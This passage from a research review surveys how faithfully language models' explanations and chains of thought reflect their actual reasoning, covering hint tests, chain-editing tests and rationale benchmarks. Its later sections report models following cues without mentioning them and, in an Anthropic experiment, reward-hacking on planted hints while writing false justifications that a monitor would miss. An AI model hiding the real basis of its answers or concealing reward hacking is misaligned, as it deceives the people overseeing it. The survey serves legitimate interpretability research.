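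The design guarantees that an unselected word can affect the rating only by influencing the selection. As with the extract-then-classify models in ERASER, the generator could still encode the answer in its choice of words, for example by selecting "the" for five stars. Lei and colleagues found that 96.3 percent of the words selected for appearance came from sentences people had marked as being about appearance, compared with 80.6 percent for an attention model that selected about as many words. This makes such a crude code unlikely, but agreement with human markings measures only plausibility.

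Even a faithful selection shows only which words the encoder used. The same beer review mentions "a limited amount of carbonation", and an encoder might count this phrase for or against the beer when rating its appearance. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, concludes that evidence alone is not an explanation, because it doesn't show how it leads to the label. Rudin had made a similar complaint about saliency maps.

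### Learning to write reasons from people

Free text can state how the words in the input relate to the answer. One premise in the SNLI dataset describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral", and a human explanation reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

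Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected written explanations for SNLI's roughly 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential and wrote why the label was right. Because the workers already had the label, their explanations may not reflect how they would have decided themselves. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) makes this criticism of many explanation datasets. A model trained to imitate such explanations learns to write plausible justifications for labels.

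Camburu and colleagues tried two arrangements:

- In predict-and-explain, a network computes a set of features from the sentence pair and uses them to choose a label. A second component then writes an explanation from the same features and the chosen label. Accuracy was 83.96 percent, against 84.01 percent for the same network without explanations. The design guarantees nothing about faithfulness, and the explanation comes too late to influence the label.
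- In explain-then-predict, one network writes an explanation of the pair, and a separate network chooses the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.71 percent in the better version. Here the explanation must influence the label, because the second network receives nothing else.

Explain-then-predict offers a stronger guarantee than chain-of-thought does, because a model that writes a chain-of-thought can still read the question when it answers. But the first network might choose a label and encode it in the wording of its explanation. Crowdworkers often wrote "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "X implies Y" for entailments, and a network that read only the human explanations recovered the label 96.83 percent of the time. When Camburu and colleagues scored a sample of 100 explanations by hand, explain-then-predict scored 64 percent and predict-and-explain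 scored 35 percent. Explain-then-predict's labels were right more often than its explanations, so some right labels probably came from wrong or incomplete reasons.

### Models that contradict themselves

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for inputs that would make the explain-then-predict model contradict its own explanations. Their search had three steps:

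1. They trained a reverse network that takes a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis that the explanation would fit.
2. They turned each of the model's explanations into a contradictory one, by deleting "not" or by switching templates. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep".
3. They had the reverse network write a hypothesis for the contradictory explanation, gave it to the model with the original premise, and checked whether the model produced that exact explanation.

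For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the model explained one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". The search produced 540 distinct contradictory pairs from 9,824 test items. In a sample of 100, 82 percent of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5 percent of the test set. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed, so the model may seldom contradict itself on ordinary inputs.

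Camburu and colleagues point out that a contradiction between two explanations does not prove that either is unfaithful. The model may have reasoned badly on one input and described that reasoning accurately. This is quite likely for explain-then-predict models. For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", the model wrongly answered "contradiction". Its second network had read only the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside, so that false statement was the model's actual basis for the label.

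### Whether the label and the rationale depend on the same things

The explain-then-predict design works less well when a reason makes sense only next to its question. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, give the example of a multiple-choice question about what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". A network given only this explanation has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without knowing the question. On one version of CoS-E, a dataset of such questions with human explanations, a network given only the explanation got 68.6 percent right, and one also given the question got 80.8 percent.

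Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore studied models that produce the label and the rationale together. A large network could learn to produce them as two unrelated tasks, so the researchers used the language model T5 to test for a connection in two ways.

In the first test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the noise had degraded only the labels or only the rationales, the two could not have been closely connected. On CoS-E, both remained good with a noise variance of up to 15, and both failed at 20. In the second test, which followed ROAR, they removed the input words with the largest gradients for the label, retrained the model and measured the quality of its rationales. They then repeated the process, removing the words with the largest gradients for the rationale and measuring the quality of the labels. Removing the words that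 mattered to one output damaged the other more than removing random words did.

Wiegreffe and colleagues say that a faithful rationale must pass these tests, but that passing does not make a rationale faithful. The tests are rather easy to pass. The answer and the rationale come from the same encoder, so enough noise will ruin both, regardless of how they are connected. Any sensible justification will also draw on the words that matter to the answer, even if it does not reflect how the model reached that answer.

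### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted a word or short phrase into a model's input and, if the answer changed, checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the insertion. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

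They tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as well as text produced by a second network trained for the purpose. The models were versions of T5 that explained before or after answering. For the model with the worst result on each dataset, the search found an insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation for 37 percent of e-SNLI items, 52 percent of ComVE (another common-sense dataset) and 59 percent of CoS-E.

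Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. The search tried up to 32 insertions per item and counted the item if any of them succeeded, so more attempts would have raised the rates. An insertion might also change the answer indirectly, by making the model focus on other words. Atanasova and colleagues assume that the explanation should still mention the insertion in that case. That is reasonable if the explanation has to account for why the answer changed, but less so if it has to describe what the model relied on in the edited text.

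A model can also pass the test too easily, because an explanation that copies the whole hypothesis will always contain the inserted word, even if it explains very little. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* argues that such tests measure only self-consistency, and that objection applies here too.

Their other test builds a new input from the explanation and checks whether the model still gives the same answer, much as ERASER's sufficiency score does for extracts. One model labeled a pair of sentences neutral because "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". When the explanation was turned into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model answered "entailment". Up to 40 percent of explanations failed this test on ComVE, and far fewer failed on e-SNLI. Overall, models that explained before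 answering did no better than models that explained an answer already chosen, and in most cases they did slightly worse.

The insertion test is still used. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) runs it with 20 GPT-generated adjectives or adverbs per item. Tests that plant a bias in the prompt and check whether the chain-of-thought mentions it work the same way.

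### Explanations that give the answer away

A simulatability score measures how much better an observer predicts the model's answer from the input and the explanation than from the input alone. But an explanation that reads "the answer is B because B is correct" would score very well. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem leakage, and counts an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this definition, about 85 percent of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97 percent of those in e-SNLI leak.

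Their adjusted score, LAS, computes the improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking items and averages the two:

LAS = ½ (LAS₁ + LAS₀)

LAS₁ is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it on leaking items, and LAS₀ is the same difference on the others. Here is an invented case with 1,000 items:

| Items | Number | Right from the input alone | Right with the explanation as well | Gain |
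|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 630 | 855 | 0.25 |
| Not leaking | 100 | 60 | 57 | −0.03 |

Without the adjustment, the gain is (912 − 690)/1000, or about 0.22. LAS is (0.25 − 0.03)/2 = 0.11, because the 100 non-leaking items together count as much as the 900 leaking ones.

The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but doesn't remove it. Here the explanations that don't leak make the observer slightly less accurate, so the score is positive only because of those that do. Some or all of the 0.25 may come from the leak itself, because the baseline is no explanation. Reporting the gains for leaking and non-leaking explanations separately is safer. Hase and colleagues do not consider leaking a fault in itself, because good human explanations usually leak too.

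The observer was another T5 model. Human explanations scored 4.3 percentage points on SNLI and 14.7 on CommonsenseQA, the question set behind CoS-E. The best model scored 6.7 and 10.3. It writes an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, so each explanation is an argument for an answer it was given. A model that wrote explanations without being given an answer scored −15.8 on SNLI, because those that did not leak the model's answer tended to mislead the observer.

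LAS scores depend on the observer. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with another language model, RoBERTa, the score for human explanations on SNLI dropped from 4.3 to −1.1. Three of the researchers also acted as observers on 600 items, and their item-level scores correlated only moderately with T5's (0.29). Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so asking people which explanations they like would reward leakage.

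### The comparison with people

*WT5?!* (2020), which trained T5 to explain its predictions, includes the caveat that "much like humans" the model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. The evidence usually cited for this view of people is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977).

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. As in the insertion test, the experimenters knew one cause of the choice and checked whether the explanations mentioned it.

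Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible, as an outsider might, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. In their test, women read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who had not read the file predicted the effects from a brief summary of each detail. The two groups' answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups came close to the true effects for ratings of intelligence, where the true causes were also the plausible ones. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the raters' reports correlated with the true effects at only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11.

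Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied in nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had counted. On average, the reports correlated with weights estimated from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of them. The two findings are compatible, since people may know how they weighed kitchen quality against traffic noise and still miss the effect of an object's position on a table.

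Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations do call for a higher standard for algorithms. The comparison with humans also doesn't help someone who needs to know why a model gave an answer, because resembling a human explanation doesn't make an unfaithful one more informative. Testers can often demand more of a model than of a human judge, since they can rerun the model on an edited input as many times as necessary.

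Tan uses the same psychology to warn that if people often cannot report how they reached a judgment, researchers should not assume that human explanations are a ground truth for training models or grading model explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson to caution that a coherent and convincing account need not describe the process that produced an outcome.

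Recent work has applied a version of their observer comparison to language models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' statements about themselves describe other models about as well, which resembles the match between raters and observers in 1977. The evidence is mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. It also cites a study of judgments about language in which similarity between models largely accounted for the apparent advantage of self-report.

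## The first tests of chain-of-thought as explanation, 2022 to 2024

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) mainly wanted to improve language models' answers. They put a few worked examples with written-out steps in the prompt, and the model then wrote its own steps before answering. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model whose examples contained only answers replied 27. When the examples included steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the answer right.

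Wei and colleagues listed "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" among the attractions of chain-of-thought prompting. The steps suggest how the model might have reached its answer, and a developer can look for the one that went wrong. In the same sentence, they acknowledged that fully characterizing the computations behind an answer "remains an open question". They also read 50 chains that had led to right answers on math problems and found the reasoning correct in all but two, but a model can write correct reasoning for an answer it reached in some other way.

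### What changes when the text comes first

A chain-of-thought can be one of the causes of an answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards. This allows a new kind of experiment, in which the tester changes the chain but not the question and sees whether the answer changes. Wei and colleagues had already tried something similar by changing the examples in the prompt. When the examples gave the steps after the answer, or replaced them with a row of dots, the models solved about as many school math problems as with no steps at all. On these problems, the steps helped only if they came first and had some content. These results are averages over a whole dataset, so they do not show whether a particular chain produced a particular answer.

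### Cues that the chain leaves out

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran what are now called hint tests. Like Atanasova and colleagues with their inserted words, they planted a cause and looked for it in the explanation. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that language models had found difficult, with 330 questions per task. Two of their cues had nothing to do with the content of the question:

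- The prompt contained solved multiple-choice examples, with the options reordered so that the right one was always (A).
- The user suggested a randomly chosen option as the answer and asked what the model thought.

Turpin and colleagues found that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on questions where the cue pointed to a wrong option. The chains of thought supported the wrong option and almost never mentioned the cue. In another experiment, the models relied on social stereotypes but justified their answers on other grounds.

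The size of the effect depends on the cue and the model. Reordering the options lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points in one case. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used the same reordering cue on a related model with different questions, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered their model's accuracy by 21.3 points.

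*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), by Chua, Rees and colleagues including Turpin, gives an example of how a chain of thought adapts to a cue. Asked about oil spills, GPT-3.5 generated an argument that oil usually reduces the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it generated an argument that oil can break down and increase those nutrients. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it satisfactory. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 answers that had followed one of nine cues, and for most cues they found no answer that mentioned the cue. When the cue was a user's suggestion, GPT-3.5's answers mentioned it in 4 percent of cases.

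They then trained GPT-3.5 to answer prompts containing a suggestion with the reasoning it had written when there was none. On new tasks, this reduced the effect of suggestions by 86 percent and the effect of eight other cues by an average of 37 percent. Mentions of the suggestion fell from 4 percent to zero. The training therefore made the chains more accurate by weakening the suggestion's hidden influence. When the model still followed a suggestion, its chain still did not mention it.

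Turpin and colleagues showed that these chains were incomplete, because they omitted a cue that changed the model's answer. This does not show that the model ignored its chain, since the cue may have changed the reasoning, which may then have produced the answer.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Whether the chain affects the answer was the subject of Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic. They used an unnamed model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains per question. The chains averaged four sentences. Each of their four tests was meant to rule out one way in which a chain could be unfaithful:

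- Early answering cuts the chain after each sentence and asks for the answer. If the answer is the same however little of the chain remains, the model may have settled it before writing the reasoning.
- Adding mistakes checks for the same thing. A second model rewrites one sentence with an error, and the first model continues the chain from there and answers.
- Filler tokens replace the chain with rows of dots. If dots help as much as reasoning does, the benefit comes from the extra computation that additional tokens allow, and the model may be doing work that the text does not show.
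- Paraphrasing has a model that cannot see the question reword the start of the chain. If accuracy drops, the original wording may have carried information in a code that people cannot read.

The early answering score is the area above a curve showing how often a model gives its eventual answer when only part of its chain is kept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes four-sentence chains. It gives its eventual answer 40 percent of the time with no chain, 45 percent after one sentence, 60 after two, 85 after three and 100 after all four. The shortfalls from 100 are 60, 55, 40, 15 and 0. Averaging each neighbouring pair gives 57.5, 47.5, 27.5 and 7.5, and the mean of these is 35, so the area is 0.35. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this method, the trapezoid rule, for their version of the score. Lanham and colleagues then average over chains of different lengths, weighted by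 how common each length is.

A higher score means that the model relied on more of its chain, but the score also depends on where in the chain the answer changes. If the first sentence settles the answer, so that the curve runs 20, 100, 100, 100, 100, the score is only 0.10, even though removing the whole chain would change the answer 80 percent of the time.

The table shows the scores for both tests, along with accuracy in percent.

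| Questions | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
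| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain of thought changed more than 60 percent of the answers in algebra and fewer than 10 percent in each of the three science sets. On LogiQA it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only about one point, so it must have turned nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

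In one of the algebra questions, 30 percent of an imaginary people own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and chose 7.2 percent. After the second model changed 24 to 20 in the chain, the first model continued to 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The answer clearly followed the text in this case, but other outcomes are harder to interpret. An unchanged answer may mean that the model ignored its chain or that it later corrected the error. Some answers would also have changed without any mistake, because the model samples the rest of the chain afresh.

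Rows of dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight sets, and long rows lowered it slightly on two. Extra tokens alone therefore did not help this model, though researchers later trained models that do benefit from them. Paraphrasing left accuracy nearly the same on almost all tasks, so the benefit is unlikely to come from a code in the wording. However, a code in the choice of which facts to mention would survive a paraphrase.

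### Questions the model can answer without a chain

*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 essay, objects to tests that insert a mistake into a model's chain of thought and score the model as less faithful if it contradicts the mistake and answers correctly. The essay asks readers to imagine that an experimenter wants them to name the most common language in Paris. A machine takes over their voice, says that everyone in France speaks Italian, and releases control just before the last word of the answer. A reader who then says "French" is telling the truth, even though it contradicts the preceding sentences.

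The essay uses causal diagrams to generalize the point. Lanham and colleagues test for the pattern question → chain → answer. But if a question is easy, the model may work out the answer internally at once, and that work may produce both the answer and the chain. Cutting the chain would then not change the answer, even if the chain were an accurate report. Even when the answer does depend on the chain, the chain may be unfaithful, since it could influence the answer through a hidden code while giving a false reason.

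Lanham and colleagues had said that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful. A low score shows that the model did not need the chain, so a reader needs some other reason to believe it. The essay is right that a low score does not show the chain to be false.

The same problem affects Lanham and colleagues' best-known finding, that larger models write less faithful chains. They compared models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters by how often each gave the same answer with and without a chain. On seven of the eight sets, a chain changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's. On addition problems, the answers agreed more often as models grew and as the sums got easier. They concluded that a model produces faithful reasoning on a task only at a certain level of ability "(but no higher)". But a model that is always right with and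 without a chain gives the same answers both ways, so it gets the worst possible score whatever its chains contain.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They too found that answers changed less often in more capable models. Some of the smallest models also scored as unfaithful, though, largely because they kept choosing the same letter whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the score by a measure of that habit:

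normalized score = (share of answers unchanged by the chain) / (share of letters unchanged after shuffling the options)

The result tracked accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. This led them to doubt that the measure captures faithfulness. But part of the relation may come from the correction itself, since R² was 0.025 before it. A model that always chooses (A) scores 1/1 = 1, while one that is always right on four-option questions scores 1/0.25 = 4, because the right answer keeps its letter after shuffling only a quarter of the time. Their doubt is still reasonable, because of the ceiling that perfect accuracy imposes.

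If larger models depend less on their chains because the tasks are easier for them, they should still depend on those chains when a task is hard enough. The essay gives a reason to expect this. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

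In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. Among the Qwen3 models, the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) reached the result that followed from the wrong arrangement 16 to 18 percent of the time, and the largest (14 billion) did so 97 to 100 percent of the time. Without written steps, every capable model performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps.

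Small models often fail to follow an edit because they cannot track the boxes. But among the capable models, reliance still increased with size when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. On this task, the effect of size is the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues found. The two results would be consistent if a model depends on its chain when a problem is too hard for it to solve internally. On problems with only two swaps, the larger models had begun to succeed without a chain, and Xin expects reliance to eventually fall on such problems.

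The 2023 and 2024 results come from old models. Turpin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and Lanham and colleagues' model wrote about four sentences before answering. Developers had not used reinforcement learning to train any of these models to reason at length, as they do with current ones. Even Xin's models are small, and Xin switched off the reasoning mode of those that had one. Researchers still use the test designs, and Anthropic's 2025 hint tests on reasoning models follow Turpin and colleagues' approach.

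### Complete chains and effective chains

The essay also argues that there is no reason to expect a language model's explanations to be more complete than people's. People leave out many of the influences on their decisions, some because they are unaware of them and others because a full list would be endless.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands that a chain mention everything, but it is weaker against Turpin and colleagues' cases, where the missing factor decided the answer. The oil-spill chain also asserted the opposite of what the model had written without the cue. A reader who took it as the model's settled view of oil and plants would wrongly predict the answer to the same question in a neutral prompt. Chua and colleagues define this problem as a mismatch between an explanation and the model's behaviour on other inputs, which is the simulatability view of faithfulness.

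The essay originally treated both papers as tests of the same pattern, question → chain → answer. It supposed that Turpin and colleagues' chains had stayed roughly constant while the answers changed, which would mean that something besides the chain had determined the answer. The writer later added a note withdrawing that account. In the oil-spill case, the reasoning changed along with the answer, so the answer may have depended entirely on the chain.

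The two papers in fact ask different questions. Turpin and colleagues' test asks whether the chain names a cause that the tester knows about, which is a question about completeness. Lanham and colleagues' early answering and added mistakes ask whether the chain has an effect on the answer. A model can do well on either and badly on the other:

- Asked whether 3! is 3 or 6, a model reads the user's suggestion of 3, writes "3! = 3" and answers 3. If it would have answered 6 without that line, the chain had an effect, but it leaves out the suggestion that produced it.
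- Asked about the language of Paris, a model ignores a wrong suggestion, writes a correct sentence about France and answers "French". No cue is missing from the chain, and deleting the chain would change nothing.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on one model and got different results from each. They compared ordinary chain-of-thought with two ways of breaking a question into subquestions. In one, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single text. In the other, it answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question. The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

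| Form of reasoning | Early-answering score (0 to 100) | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy change with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 10.8 | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 11.7 | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 20.5 | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

When the model wrote its subquestions and answers in one text, mistakes in the reasoning changed the final answer three times as often as with an ordinary chain, so the model relied more on what it had written. But cues it didn't mention also influenced it more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the measures equal weight and judged this form more faithful than ordinary chain-of-thought. Someone who cared mostly about hidden influences could reverse that ranking, and there is no ground truth for how much each measure should count. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts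 did best on all three measures, probably because the user's suggestion never reached the subquestions, but overall accuracy was 81.8 percent, against 86.0 for ordinary chains.

Zaman and Srivastava later combined the tests on the same answers. They took answers that had followed a hint without mentioning it, replaced the chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the chain had affected the answer without mentioning the hint. Model size may also affect these two properties differently. Dependence on the chain rose steeply with size in Xin's experiment, whereas *Lie to Me* (2026) found almost no relation between the size of 12 reasoning models and how often they mentioned hints.

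### The charge that the tests measure only self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank's general objection, that such tests only compare a model's outputs with one another, applies to both papers. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, they supported it by comparing the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results often conflicted. On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model passed the cue test on 1 percent of examples and the early answering test on 53 percent. GPT-2, a much weaker model, passed the cue test on every example but did not pass the early answering test on any.

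These conflicts do not discredit the tests, because some measure a chain's completeness and others its effect on the answer. GPT-2's answers hardly responded to changes in the text, so neither a suggestion nor its own chain swayed them. Both verdicts on GPT-2 are correct, but its perfect score on the cue test does not show that it explains itself well. Some of the disagreement is also noise, since models write a different chain each time, and the scores varied considerably when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests.

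They raise two further objections. The first is that a model may not recognize a cue, such as a run of (A) answers, and so can't be expected to mention it. The model would then not be concealing the cue, but its chain would still omit a cause of the answer. The second is that when a chain barely improves accuracy, an unchanged answer in Lanham and colleagues' tests may mean only that the model relied on the question, as in the Paris example.

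The criticism that these tests measure only self-consistency applies to some tests more than others. Comparing two explanations for contradictions does only check whether the model is consistent. Editing a chain of thought intervenes on a step between the question and the answer, so if the answer changes, that step affected it. The change doesn't show how the model used the text, however. The model may have followed the stated argument or copied a conclusion already written in the chain.

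Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, scales both sets of contributions, and takes the cosine similarity between them. If three words contributed 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the score is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46. Identical contributions would score 1. The measure needs no planted cue or edited chain, and it gave much steadier results when they repeated it.

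Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP cannot show that an explanation is faithful, and neither can Wiegreffe and colleagues' earlier test of whether a label and its rationale depend on the same words. Parcalabescu and Frank accept this and call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency, as they do earlier tests.

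## Hint tests on reasoning models and the dispute they began, 2025 to 2026

Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct answers in math and programming, and the models learn to write at length, express doubt and go back over mistakes. This gave some reason to hope that their traces would be more faithful than the four-sentence chains of 2023. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, researchers could read its full traces and run hint tests on them.

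### How often the traces mention a hint

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with ordinary language models. They gave each model exam questions with and without a cue, and counted only the cases where the cue made the model switch to the cued answer. Models change 1 to 5 percent of their answers for no particular reason, so Chua and Evans chose cues that caused more switches than that, typically 10 to 30 percent. They instructed a second language model to accept a chain of thought only if it described the cue's effect on the answer, and not if it merely repeated the cue. The table shows the percentage of switched answers that passed.

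| Cue | Qwen's QwQ | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the right answers in the examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, described the professor's influence in 59 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for its ordinary model, V3. One Gemini trace that passed the test included the line "Let's work backward from the professor's answer". But results differed as much between cues as between models. When the user only replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model of either kind gave this as its reason for switching answers.

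A few months later, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which drew a gloomier conclusion from a similar test of R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used six kinds of hint:

- An opinion, such as the user's own guess at the answer.
- An earlier turn of the conversation in which the model has supposedly given the hinted answer already.
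- A black square beside the right option in ten examples and beside the hinted option in the question.
- A block of metadata before the question that lists the answer.
- A piece of grading code, labelled as hidden from the model, that accepts only one option.
- A message that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer and the remark that it may decide whether to use it.

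A case counted as influenced if the model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint. Some switches happen by chance, so the researchers corrected for these by assuming they spread evenly over the other options. If 20 of 100 answers to four-option questions move to the hinted option and 2 move to each of the two remaining options, about 2 of the 20 would probably have moved without the hint.

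Averaged over the hint types, Claude mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent. For the more worrying hints, such as unauthorized access, the rates were 41 percent and 19 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

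One objection is that these hints give away the answer. A commenter on the forum post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argued that a model can use such a hint with almost no reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about misbehaviour that takes long planning. Anthropic lists the same limitation and adds that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid writing down its real reasoning. Some evidence from 2026 supports this. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models and found that they often followed simple hints without saying so, but their rate of following hints that required computation was close to the baseline.

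### What training rewards

Chua and Evans suspected that ordinary models rarely mention cues because of how developers train them. A reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer, usually scores the whole response, including the chain. It has no information showing that the cue changed the answer, so it may treat a sentence about deferring to a professor as an error. Chua and Evans did not have access to developers' reward models, so they used GPT-4o instead. It favored the chains that omitted the cue, for every model and cue they tried. This evidence is indirect because a prompted GPT-4o may favor different responses than developers' reward models do.

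If scoring the chain of thought discourages a model from mentioning hints, scoring only the answer might allow the mentions to return. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way on difficult math and programming problems. The rate at which the model mentioned hints first rose by 63 percent in relative terms on MMLU and by 41 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28 percent on MMLU and 20 percent on GPQA, despite much more training. Rewarding only the answer doesn't directly encourage the model to mention hints, though it removes one reason to leave them out.

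In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. Exploiting such hints is a simple form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in more than half of the test environments they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Many wrote a false justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a model that has seen a hint argues at length that fish raises the risk of cancer, although the right answer is obesity.

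This is stronger evidence against relying on traces than the 25 and 39 percent figures, because the hint is known to have determined nearly every answer. A monitor that looked for an admission of cheating would have missed almost all of the cheating. But the exploit was as easy to use as the other hints, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could hide a hack it had to work out over many steps.

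### Four requirements for a faithful chain

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) soon used Anthropic's percentages as evidence in a more general argument. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, they argue that a chain-of-thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that many researchers, including some in medicine, treat it as if it were sufficient. They first published the paper in 2025 and later revised it.

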